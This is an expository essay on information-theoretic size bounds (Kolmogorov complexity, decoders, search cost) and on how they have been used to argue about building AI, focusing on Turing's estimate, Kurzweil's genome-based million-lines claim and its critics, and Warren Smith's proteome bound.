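# Information-theoretic size bounds as arguments about how hard AI is, and where they mislead

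## What the size of a specification measures and what it leaves out

A size bound is a claim that a system needs at most a given number of bits, based on the size of its specification or of a signal that shapes it. The human genome, from which a brain grows, fits in under a gigabyte. The code that trains a language model can run to a few thousand lines, and a reward in training may carry a single bit. Since 1950 people have used numbers like these to argue about how hard artificial intelligence is to build, when it will arrive, and how hard it will be to give it the goals its makers want. The numbers are often right or close to it, but mistakes tend to arise when people infer difficulty from them.

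Such arguments are based on the mathematics of algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. The theory establishes exactly what a short description guarantees.

### Bits and shortest programs

A bit is one choice between two options, such as 0 and 1, and eight bits make a byte. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n bits, so twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item among about a million.

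The length of a file is a poor guide to how much information it contains. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and only the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits, depends on the string's length. The digits of π look random and never end, yet a short program produces them too. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on some fixed reference machine. Most strings can be compressed very little. For any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few programs that short.

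Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine already holds y. A long novel has a large K, but if the machine holds the same novel spelled backwards, one line of code is enough. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, lists the inequality that ties the two together:

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + a small term

A program can print x by first computing y and then working out x from it, so the shortest program that prints x can be no longer than that one. This bound holds for any y, but a badly chosen y makes it too loose to be useful.

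### Which machine does the reading

In 2009 programmers made an animated film of an alien planet with a program of less than 4 kilobytes. Baez (2016) uses it in *Surprises in Logic* to show how much can come out of a little information. But the program runs on Windows XP, and Baez's friend Bruce Smith, a programmer, remarks that in fairness one should also count some of the operating system, the graphics drivers and the hardware. He adds that these would be smaller than one might expect if they were rewritten purely for compactness. Whatever turns a specification into the finished system is its decoder, and 4 kilobytes are enough to produce the film only if one already has the decoder.

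The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of decoder can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the two values of K(x) differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the languages but not on x. The proof uses a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java programs. Putting this compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer than the Java one by the length of the compiler. The same method works in the other direction.

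The choice of machine matters less as strings get longer, because C stays fixed while K grows. For a single object of fixed size, such as a genome, the theorem doesn't justify ignoring that choice, and Grünwald and Vitányi call a statement of the form K(a) = b "not very meaningful". The theorem doesn't guarantee that C is below a gigabyte, and one can always design a language in which a single instruction prints the object.

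For DNA, the decoder is a living cell, together with the chemistry and physics it runs on. To convert a bound on DNA into a bound on computer code, one needs the length of a program that does with a genome what the cell does, and nobody has written that program. It might be short, because the laws of physics take little room to write down and a simulator that started from atoms would need few further facts about biology. But that simulator would be very slow, since it would have to track every water molecule in an embryo for nine months. A simulator that skipped the water and worked with whole cells would run far faster, but it would be longer, because programmers would have to find out which biological details matter and write them in. Some decoder may be both short and fast, but the theorem does not show whether one exists. Some abilities could also take less code than DNA. For example,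 long multiplication takes a few lines of code, but no animal is born able to do it.

### Upper bounds are easy and lower bounds are not

You can prove an upper bound on K(x) by writing a program, checking that it outputs x, and measuring the program's size. Every zip archive provides such a bound if you include the size of the unzipping program. The bound can only fall, since someone may later find a shorter program. The genome is influential in arguments about AI for the same reason, because it is a specification that works, given its decoder.

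Lower bounds on program size are harder to establish than upper bounds. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, recalls a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s, where the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. When nobody could beat the best entry, they knew that this didn't prove it was the shortest possible, and they had no idea what such a proof would look like.

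Chaitin later found the reason by considering formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so mechanical that a computer can check any proof. Suppose such a system could prove, of one particular string, that its K exceeds a billion bits. Then a program could check all possible proofs in order of length, stop at the first that reaches such a conclusion, and print the string it is about. The program would need only a proof checker and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits, so it would be much shorter than a billion bits. But no program that short can print a string whose K exceeds a billion bits, so a system that proves only truths contains no such proof.

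Axioms of N bits cannot prove that any specific object has a Kolmogorov complexity K above N + c, and this limit is low. *The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1994) reports reducing c from 2,359 bits to 1,127. Baez reports Smith's guess that the limit is a few kilobytes for an ordinary programming language and ordinary arithmetic. Nearly all strings a megabyte long have a K close to a megabyte, but with a limit that low, nobody can prove this for any particular string.

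A genome or a training script can put an upper limit on the minimum size of a mind, but no one can prove that the minimum is large, even if it is. The lack of such a proof is therefore no evidence that the minimum is small. Chaitin's 1974 paper contains a claim of this unprovable kind, that computers could not yet analyse a scene or use natural language because "the programs would be too long". Computers now do both. The code that trains them is short, but the resulting weights fill many gigabytes, so whether Chaitin's guess about length was right depends on whether one measures the code or the weights.

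### An adult brain, term by term

Let g be a person's genome, e everything that reaches the brain from outside after conception, and b the adult brain. Applying the inequality twice gives

K(b) ≤ K(g) + K(e|g) + K(b|g,e) + a small term

Here K(g) is the genome's share, K(e|g) is the environment's, and K(b|g,e) is the decoder's. The decoder's share is the length of the shortest program that produces the brain from a genome and a lifetime of experience.

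A 2022 blog post, *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, roughly estimates the information needed for adult human intelligence at less than 300 megabytes, counting 75 to 115 megabytes for the relevant part of the genome and 150 megabytes for the talk that a child overhears before the age of ten. The blogger makes the large assumption that what adults say describes everyday objects well enough for sight and touch to add almost nothing to the total. The estimate also has no separate figure for the decoder.

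The blogger also leaves out randomness. Growth is noisy, so the exact wiring of one person's brain includes many accidents. A program that printed that exact brain would have to specify them all, while a program that printed some brain that works equally well could fill in those details arbitrarily. Arguments from the genome to AI usually need only a brain that works, so the omission is fair as long as nobody reads the number as the size of a particular person's mind.

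### Running, searching and learning

A size bound limits the length of a system's description. Getting a working system also involves the computation needed to run it, the search needed to find it, and the information it must learn. A short description does not make any of these small.

Turning a short specification into the finished system can take an enormous amount of computation or time, as the busy beaver game shows. Players fix a number of rules for a Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) and look for the machine that runs longest before it halts. The longest run with five rules is 47,176,870 steps, and the longest with six is unknown. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that a pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, set a record in June 2025 with a six-rule machine whose running time exceeds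 a tower of ten million tens, each the exponent of the one below. About a week later mxdys broke that record with a machine whose running time is too large to write out even as a tower, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed it as the champion in autumn 2026. Specifying a six-rule machine takes only about 58 bits, as much as seven or eight characters of plain text. As programs get longer, the longest running time for a given length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

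The size of a specification doesn't measure how much work it takes to find one that does the job. A cryptographic key is a clear example. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so its Kolmogorov complexity K cannot be much above 256 bits. Someone who intercepts a message but lacks the key has 2²⁵⁶ candidates to try, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

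Suppose the eavesdropper also has a sample of the original text, long enough to recognise the right key. A program of a few kilobytes could then recover the key by trying every possible key and printing the one that fits. The same program could recover a million other keys from their messages and samples. Together, those million keys contain 256 million random bits. Their conditional complexity, given the messages and samples, is only a few kilobytes, yet they are as safe as before.

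How hard a specification is to find depends on how much the searcher learns from a near miss, which the specification's length doesn't measure. Guessing a 256-bit key is hopeless because a guess with 255 correct bits looks no better than a guess with none. If the lock signalled each correct bit, about 256 tries would open it. Evolution and neural network training both depend on this kind of feedback, since a small improvement in an animal or network produces slightly better results, and the next step can build on it. A search for a hundred-megabyte specification may therefore succeed where a search for a 32-byte key fails.

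Learned information enters a system from its environment or training data after its initial specification is in place. A child born in Seoul and adopted by parents in Helsinki grows up speaking Finnish, although the child's genome contains no Finnish. Similarly, a language model is just some code and a set of random numbers before pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a large body of text. A bound on the finished model therefore has to include the size of that text as well as the size of the training script.

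### A short program that proves the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on a single line. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. Yet for decades anyone with a little logic could have described a program that would find a proof, provided one existed:

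1. Write out every string of symbols in order of length, starting with the strings of one character.
2. Check each string against the rules for a valid proof.
3. Stop at the first valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis and print it.

This is the listing program from Chaitin's argument with a different stopping rule. Baez quotes Smith's estimate that it takes a few hundred lines, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression. People who build small Turing machines have gone much lower. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a machine from October 2026 with 215 rules, or about half a kilobyte, that goes through all proofs in ZF, a standard system of set theory, and halts if it meets a contradiction. The hypothesis can also be stated briefly. In *Three announcements*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes a machine with 744 rules, or about two kilobytes, that halts if and only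 if the hypothesis has a counterexample. Together, a proof lister and a statement of the hypothesis take a few kilobytes.

Until November 2026 this program gave no bound, because nobody knew whether it would ever stop, and a program that runs forever prints nothing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. A listing program that uses Lean's rules of proof is therefore certain to halt, and the first proof on its list has a K of a few kilobytes.

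Nobody could wait for the listing program to find the proof. If the shortest proof were a million bits long, the program would have to go through about 2 to the power of a million candidates, a number with about 301,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Levin complexity, a variant of K that Hutter describes, accounts for this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. On that measure the listing program scores a few kilobytes plus a million bits, which is no better than a program that contains the proof and prints it.

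The few-kilobyte bound also applies to the first proof on the list, which might not be the one Alpöge published. The listing program could print the published text if we told it which item number to stop at, but that number takes about as many bits to write down as the text itself.

Ordinary rewriting has since shortened the published proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) counts 175,187 files in the original and describes a rewritten version that Luke Sernau posted on 25 November, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Its compact edition proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This is a new upper bound, and a shorter proof may follow. Both line counts also assume Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics for Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities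 note that the original builds directly on this library, so 17 million lines is an upper bound on the proof's length given Mathlib.

Checking the proof took far less work than finding it. Rubinstein reports a run on the compact edition in which Lean's own kernel and five independent checkers accepted the proof after five hours. Alpöge and Claude had learned a great deal of mathematics, which told them where to look, so they did not find the proof by going through a list. Someone who argued in 1950 that a proof of a few kilobytes' complexity must be close at hand would have been wrong by three quarters of a century. The size of the list could also have been used to argue, in October 2026, that a proof was out of reach, but one was found within weeks.

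The recipe works for more than theorems. Suppose some program passes a test, of intelligence or anything else, that a computer can score in a fixed time. A loop that tries all programs in order will find the first one that passes, so the K of that program is at most the length of the test plus a few hundred bytes for the loop. If the test is short, K is therefore small, which makes a small K weak evidence about how soon anyone will write an intelligent program.

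### Questions to put to a size bound

When assessing an argument based on a size bound, it helps to ask first whether the number covers one published proof or any valid proof, or one person's brain or any brain that works. It then helps to ask what the decoder is, since it may be a laptop, a cell, or a computer with a large library already installed, and whether the total includes the decoder's own size.

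A size bound is enough to show that a specification would fit on a disk, but other conclusions need more than the bound. Whether a computer could grow a mind from the specification depends on how much computation that would take. Whether engineers will soon write such a specification depends on how much search it takes to find one. An estimate of how much information the finished system contains has to include whatever the system learned.

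## Kurzweil's estimate that the brain needs a million lines of code

### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing (1950) estimated the size of a thinking program three years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The program had to play the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind man. That is 125 million bytes, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

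Turing then estimated the labour. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might do the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The multiplication is right if they work every day of the year (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). Most of the difficulty is in throwing nothing away, because only people who already know what to write can do that, and in 1950 nobody knew.

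Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short. He still expected the first child machine to fail, and described trying one after another, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The size of the program therefore doesn't include the work of finding it or educating it.

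### From three billion base pairs to a million lines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his forecasts about AI, replaced Turing's guess with a number from biology. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Reporting on the talk for Wired, Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, gives his calculation:

1. The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
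2. Lossless compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that is for the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. This equals a million lines of code.

Terry Sejnowski, who heads the computational neurobiology lab at the Salk Institute, agreed that about a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. His estimate is therefore for something like Turing's child machine, while Turing's 10⁹ bits also had to cover an adult's knowledge.

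The first step is sound. Six billion bits are 750 million bytes, and the complete human sequence biologists use today has 3.1 billion letters, which take just under 780 million bytes.

The compressed figure is less secure, and Kurzweil changed it several times. In *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001), a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes and remarked that Microsoft Word was larger. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he gave 12 million. Kurzweil (2007) gave a range of 50 to 100 million. A compressor produces a file of one size, so if these numbers came from compressing the genome, they should not differ by a factor of eight.

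### What compressors achieve on human DNA

Lossless compression has to preserve every letter. Before each letter in the sequence, a DNA compressor assigns a probability to each of the four possibilities. If it gave probability p to the letter that comes next, storing that letter takes −log₂ p bits. A compressor that can't predict the next letter at all gives each possibility a probability of 1/4 and needs two bits per letter. If it gave the right letter a probability of 0.9, it needs only about 0.15 bits.

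*JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) combines two main ways of predicting the next letter in a genome. One counts which letters have followed the same short run of letters earlier in the genome. The other finds an earlier stretch that matches the latest dozen or so letters and predicts that the match will continue. After h correct guesses and m wrong ones, it gives its next guess a probability of (h+1)/(h+m+2), which rises with each correct guess. In the slowest and most thorough mode, a neural network blends the predictions.

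With this program, Sousa and colleagues compressed the complete human genome to about 539 million bytes, then the best result on a public benchmark. That is 1.4 bits per letter, a saving of less than a third. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes would require 0.13 bits per letter. The 2026 paper *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports a similar result from a quite different method, a small language model trained on DNA from many species. The model reaches 1.47 bits per letter, or roughly 570 million bytes, which put it fourth on the same benchmark.

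Kurzweil expected much more compression because the genome is repetitive. His usual example is Alu, a sequence about 300 letters long that by his count occurs 300,000 times. But the copies are old, and each has picked up its own mutations, which a lossless file must record. If a copy differs from the original at one letter in ten, recording the positions and letters of the differences takes about 190 bits, compared with 600 bits for the full copy. For 300,000 copies this comes to seven million bytes, so this one family of repeats would take up a seventh of Kurzweil's total.

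A much smaller file, small enough to email, can convey one person's genome to someone who already has a standard reference genome. Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, cite an estimate that one person's genome differs from the reference by about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6%. The file's size bounds the conditional complexity K(x|y), where x is the person's genome and y is the reference. Anyone specifying a brain from scratch has to count the size of the reference too.

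The genome's Kolmogorov complexity might be far below 539 million bytes, and no one can prove otherwise. But researchers have published more than forty specialised DNA compressors since 1993, and JARVIS3 improved on its predecessor by an average of 1.2%. Nothing in these results suggests that a further tenfold reduction is possible.

### How much of the genome matters

In 2007, Kurzweil said he had used compression together with "knowledge of the structure of the genome". This suggests that he was estimating how much of the genome does something. That suits his purpose better than the size of a compressed file, because a specification can leave out a stretch of DNA that could have almost any letters without affecting the brain.

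How much of the genome matters is uncertain. Zhao, Liu and colleagues note in *GeneZip* that protein-coding regions make up only about 2% of it. At two bits a letter, those regions take about 16 million bytes. Other DNA controls when and where cells make each protein, and a brain could not develop without it. To find such DNA, biologists compare the genomes of many mammals and look for stretches that natural selection has kept from changing. These comparisons put the preserved share at roughly a tenth of the human genome, or about 78 million bytes, but they can miss DNA that became useful only recently in human evolution. Estimates that count any DNA with biochemical activity are several times higher, but cells copy a lot of DNA into RNA whether or not it does anything for them.

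Kurzweil's 50 million bytes lie between the 16 million for proteins and the 78 million for everything preserved. So his number is a reasonable rough estimate of the genome's functional information, even though lossless compression, the method he named for getting it, gives a result more than ten times larger.

### Half a genome and 25 bytes a line

Ganapati gives no source for the claim that half of the information is for the brain, and it is hard to see how one would measure it. Neurons and liver cells both use the genes that build cell membranes or release energy from sugar. The brain's share is therefore much larger if one counts every gene that neurons use than if one counts only the genes that nothing else uses. A cautious version of the argument would use the whole genome, which would only double the estimate.

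The report also has no source for the conversion from bytes to lines of code. Dividing 25 million bytes by a million lines gives 25 bytes a line, which is plausible for a short line of ordinary source code. But Kurzweil's figure is a compressed size, and ordinary source code contains a lot of redundancy. If code compresses to a quarter of its size, 25 million compressed bytes correspond to 100 million bytes of source, or four million lines.

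### The estimate at Turing's rate

Turing's thousand digits a day are 125 bytes, or five of Kurzweil's lines. At that rate 25 million bytes take 200,000 days, which is about 550 worker-years. Turing's team of sixty would finish in nine years. The same conversion works for the other sizes:

| What one counts | Million bytes | Million lines, at 25 bytes | Worker-years at Turing's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
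| Whole genome, uncompressed | 779 | 31 | 17,100 |
| Whole genome, JARVIS3 | 539 | 22 | 11,800 |
| The tenth that selection preserves | 78 | 3.1 | 1,700 |
| Kurzweil's figure for the genome | 50 | 2 | 1,100 |
| Kurzweil's figure for the brain | 25 | 1 | 550 |
| Protein-coding regions | 16 | 0.6 | 340 |

The calculation measures the time needed to write down a program that the programmers already know. A large company could write even the amount of code in the top row, since five thousand programmers would finish it in three and a half years. If the calculation measured the difficulty of the project, some company or government could have finished an artificial brain decades ago.

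The calculation also leaves out the computing power and memory needed to run the result. Dharmendra Modha, a researcher at IBM, estimated in Ganapati's report that simulating the human cortex would take at least 36.8 petaflops (nearly 37 million billion operations a second) and 3.2 petabytes of memory. That memory is more than a hundred million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes, because a running simulation has to store the state of every connection, and the genome is far too small to list them. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku passed both figures in 2020, but there was still no adequate description of a brain to run on it.

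Kurzweil knew that a small design can produce a large result. He compared this to the Mandelbrot set, a shape whose formula has about six characters but whose picture shows new detail at every magnification. The comparison explains how a small genome could yield an intricate brain. It also suggests that reverse engineering the brain may be hard, because scientists would have to work back from the result to the design, like finding the formula from the picture.

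### The dispute with Myers

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the calculation within days in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He rejected its premise that the design of the brain is in the genome. He wrote that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and some conditional logic about when to use them. The brain takes shape during development, as cells signal to one another and respond to their surroundings, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Getting a brain from the DNA would require simulating all of development.

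One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids. He wrote that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce it to about 12 bytes of code. But what RHEB does in the brain depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to work that out by experiment because they could not deduce it from the sequence.

The 12-byte figure is unfair to Kurzweil. Three DNA letters encode each amino acid, so RHEB takes 1,104 bits, or 138 bytes. The large saving Kurzweil got from compression was an average over the whole genome and came mostly from repeats. Genes for proteins hardly compress at all, and Szewczyk and Rahmann cite a 1999 paper titled "Protein is incompressible". The rest of Myers's example is sound, though. Neither 12 bytes nor 138 describe what RHEB does, because the cell, which is the decoder in this report's terms, supplies the chemistry that gives the sequence its effect.

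Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out how the brain functions from its DNA. He had used the genome to estimate how complex the brain's design is, in answer to people who thought that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. This was one of several arguments he gave. Another was that the brain's design is repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. Kurzweil expected scientists to learn how the brain works by studying the brain itself, with better scanners and with models of one region after another. He had described that plan in 2001, before the criticism.

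In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers denied that the genome sets any bound. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions keep adding more, the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the outcome. By Kurzweil's reasoning, he wrote, one could count the transistors in an Intel processor and announce how little information it takes to create Microsoft Word and every computer game.

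The processor analogy counters the view that the genome bounds an adult's mind, because an adult's knowledge comes from outside the genome, just as Word comes from outside the chip. But Kurzweil's claim was about the brain before it learns from the world. Saying that interactions add information isn't enough to refute that claim, because extra bits can come only from the environment, chance, or the decoder. Myers noted that each pyramidal neuron (a common type in the cortex) is as individual as a snowflake, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. A simulation can fill in chance differences at random, and differences that come from experience count as learned information.

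The neurologist Steven Novella assessed the exchange a few days later in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He noted that both men agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone, and his view of their remaining disagreement was closer to Myers's. Novella argued that a brain does not exist before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, depth perception needs both eyes, and the language areas need to hear language. He also objected that the brain's repeated modules are not just copies, since each connects to the rest of the brain and the body in its own way. Still, Novella thought Myers was too harsh, and credited Kurzweil with seeing that some technologies improve exponentially.

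Novella's point about development means that a simulation grown from the 25 million bytes would also need a body, or a good substitute for one, and a stream of experience from early on. This weakens the size estimate less than Novella thought. Children develop working vision in many different homes, so a simulation would need a reasonably normal environment but not a particular one.

### The unknown decoder and the space of programs

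Online commenters found weaknesses that the two main disputants had mostly missed. One was the constant in the invariance theorem, the unknown extra length that a translation from cells to computers may need. Kurzweil thought that counting the cell's ribosomes and enzymes would not change the order of magnitude of his estimate. That may be right for a list of the parts, since the genome already encodes most of them, but it doesn't cover a program that calculates how those parts interact.

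ewjordan (2010), in *Complexity of Intelligence*, a blog post, tried to rescue the bound by changing what it is a bound on. Simulating a brain would probably take more than 50 million bytes, for the reasons Myers gave. Matching the brain's abilities is another matter. The blogger argued that if a task takes N bytes in one programming system, it should take roughly N bytes or fewer in another, unless the first system is specially suited to the task. DNA is specially suited to folding proteins and building things that copy themselves. The blogger saw no reason why it should be specially suited to intelligence, and therefore thought it overwhelmingly probable that 50 million bytes of computer code would be enough.

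This is the best version of the argument, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. Evolution selected brains that took little DNA to specify, so they may well rely on things that cells and chemistry already provide, such as molecules that spread through tissue and signal each cell's position. A programmer would have to code those things or replace them. But arithmetic and some other tasks suit computers better, so the constant could make the program longer or shorter than the genome, and the genome gives a reasonable first guess with a wide margin of error. More than a decade later, the programmer John Carmack argued for a far shorter program.

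Kurzweil's estimate could be far off and still count against the claim he set out to refute, that the brain needs trillions of lines of code. A trillion lines at 25 bytes each come to 25 trillion bytes, over 30,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. Anyone who still believed the claim would have to explain what in the cell's chemistry takes that much code to imitate.

The other objection was to the date, and it applies even if a million lines would be enough. One commenter asked why anybody should be expected to produce the right million lines within twenty years, given how many programs of that length there are. ewjordan joked about the same problem, counting 2^400,000,000 candidates for a file of 50 million bytes. For Kurzweil's 25 million bytes there are 2^200,000,000 candidates, a number with about 60 million digits.

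This means we can't infer from the program's size when it will arrive. It doesn't show that the date is far off, since programmers get feedback and don't draw programs at random. Kurzweil answered that scientists have a working brain to copy from. But then his forecast depends on how fast scanning and modelling improve, and the million lines add little to it. Myers criticized this part of the case, saying that Kurzweil had given no measure of how much scientists understood about the brain or still had to learn, so "exponential" progress could not yield a date.

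### What became of the forecast

The year 2020 in the headline came from the press reports. Ganapati wrote that Kurzweil thought reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, and that he meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. According to ewjordan, the ten-year figure came from Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project. Others were optimistic too. An article in Scientific American mentioned predictions that a first wave of results would arrive within the decade.

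By the end of 2020, nobody had reverse-engineered the human brain. In 2024, researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Even a complete diagram does not explain how the circuits work.

Myers also predicted, correctly, that in 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein sequence and derive a complete description of its functions, and that biologists would not have a complete, quantitative account of every protein in brain development. He had named protein folding as an unsolved first step, but progress on it was quick. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments could. A protein's shape is far from a full account of what it does in a growing brain, but this progress shows that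 gaps in biological knowledge should not be assumed to be permanent.

Kurzweil's own dates were later than the headline's. In 2001 he expected affordable hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030. In 2002 he called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the human brain within 25 years, or by 2027. When O'Keefe (2013) asked him about a functioning artificial brain in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". These dates refer to different achievements, and Novella had already observed that a phrase like the brain's "basic functions" is vague enough for someone to claim success at any point.

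The AI systems of 2026 can do much of what Kurzweil wanted from an artificial brain, including conversation and original mathematics. Their makers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text rather than modelling the brain region by region. The abilities Kurzweil forecast may therefore arrive by his date without the detailed brain model he expected to produce them.

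## Counting the genetic difference between humans and other animals

Kurzweil counted everything the genome contributes to a brain. But mice and chimpanzees also grow brains, using largely the same genes as humans. To bound what makes humans intelligent, one might therefore subtract the shared part and estimate the fewest bits that would turn an unintelligent animal into an intelligent one. The smallest estimate of this difference is 6 kilobytes.

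### Smith's ten stages from DNA to culture

That answer comes from the mathematician Warren Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*. He describes human development as a chain of ten stages, in which information passes from DNA through RNA and proteins to cells, the growing brain and finally culture. These are some of his estimates:

| Stage | Bits |
|---|---|
| All human DNA | 5.8 billion |
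| DNA that codes for proteins or regulates genes | 100 million |
| Proteome | 2.4 or 32.4 million |
| Synapses in the brain | 200 trillion |
| A person's memory | 10 billion to 10 trillion |
| Books in the world's libraries | 10 trillion |

The narrowest stage is the proteome. Smith uses the word for the whole network of chemical reactions that runs a cell, though biologists usually use it for the cell's full set of proteins. He describes the network with equations for how fast the amount of each chemical rises or falls, given the amounts of the others. Someone who had these equations and the starting amounts in a fertilised egg could in principle compute the growth of the body and brain. Smith therefore treats the length of this description as a bound on everything that follows.

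His count rests on these assumptions:

1. A cell has 33,000 chemicals that matter, made up of 23,000 proteins (one per gene) and 10,000 others.
2. Two other chemicals directly affect each one. Naming the pair takes about 29 bits.
3. Eight coefficients describe how strongly each chemical interacts with others and with itself. Each coefficient takes six bits, enough to give it to within about 11%.
4. The starting amount of each chemical takes five bits.

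That makes 82 bits per chemical, or about 2.7 million in all. Smith's total is 2.4 million, apparently because he used natural logarithms for the pairs instead of base 2. In a second model he also counts the pieces of RNA that human cells cut and splice when they read a gene. This raises the number of chemicals to 414,800 and his total to 32.4 million bits (37 million with base 2). The difference matters little because he allows for an error of a factor of three either way and many of his inputs are guesses.

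Smith also corrects an estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum, which is based on what proteins do rather than on their sequences. In one experiment, about one in 10¹¹ random protein chains could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. If proteins that do other jobs are equally rare, specifying a protein by its job takes about 37 bits, compared with about 1,300 for a typical protein's sequence. Counting 37 bits for each human protein and doubling the total to allow for regulation gives 1.7 million bits. But the shorter description is useful only to someone who can do the search, because finding a protein that fits it means trying about 10¹¹ chains.

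Smith's last step is to divide by 50. People often say that human and chimpanzee genomes are 98% alike, so he assigns 2% of the proteome to the difference between a human and an unintelligent animal. This gives 6 kilobytes in the first model and 81 in the second. He thinks either estimate could be off by a factor of four.

### What enters after the narrowest stage

The stage of a chain with the least information limits the later stages only if no information is added along the way. If a fixed procedure computes a brain b from a proteome p, then K(b) is at most K(p) plus the length of the procedure. Besides solving equations for one cell, that procedure needs rules for the cells' shapes and positions, because cells in an embryo move, stick together and push against each other. Those rules may be short, but Smith doesn't estimate their length separately.

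Experience adds far more information. Smith puts a lifetime of visual input at 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, over a hundred million times his larger figure for the proteome. People retain little of it, so he also estimates how much they remember. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had found that people could guess 48% of the words missing from a passage they had never seen, and 63% if they had read it before. After correcting Landauer's method, Smith concludes that a reader stores about 5 bits a second. At that rate, a reader stores as many bits as his smaller figure for the proteome in 133 hours, and as many as the 6-kilobyte blueprint in less than three hours.

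Smith accepts this and agrees with Baum that culture dominates human intelligence. He says that what his bound covers is a matter of definition, and he takes it to cover whatever lets humans build and maintain a culture when chimpanzees do not. This is consistent, but it makes the kilobytes a bound on an ability to learn, so an engineer who had them would still need material to teach the machine.

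### The 2% assigned to intelligence

Dividing by 50 assumes that changing 2% of the letters in a genome changes 2% of the equations. Smith mentions a reason to doubt this in a footnote, which says that only 29% of genes code for exactly the same protein in both species. The typical human protein has picked up just one change of its own since the split. Many such changes do nothing, but a single one can alter several reactions, so the share of the network that differs could be well above or below 2%.

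The 98% figure depends on what one counts. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one alignment with the others. Using 12.5%, Smith would divide by 8 and get 38 or 506 kilobytes. But some of this DNA evolves rapidly, and some fails to align only because software handles repeats badly, so 12.5% is no better than 2% as a measure of how much brains differ.

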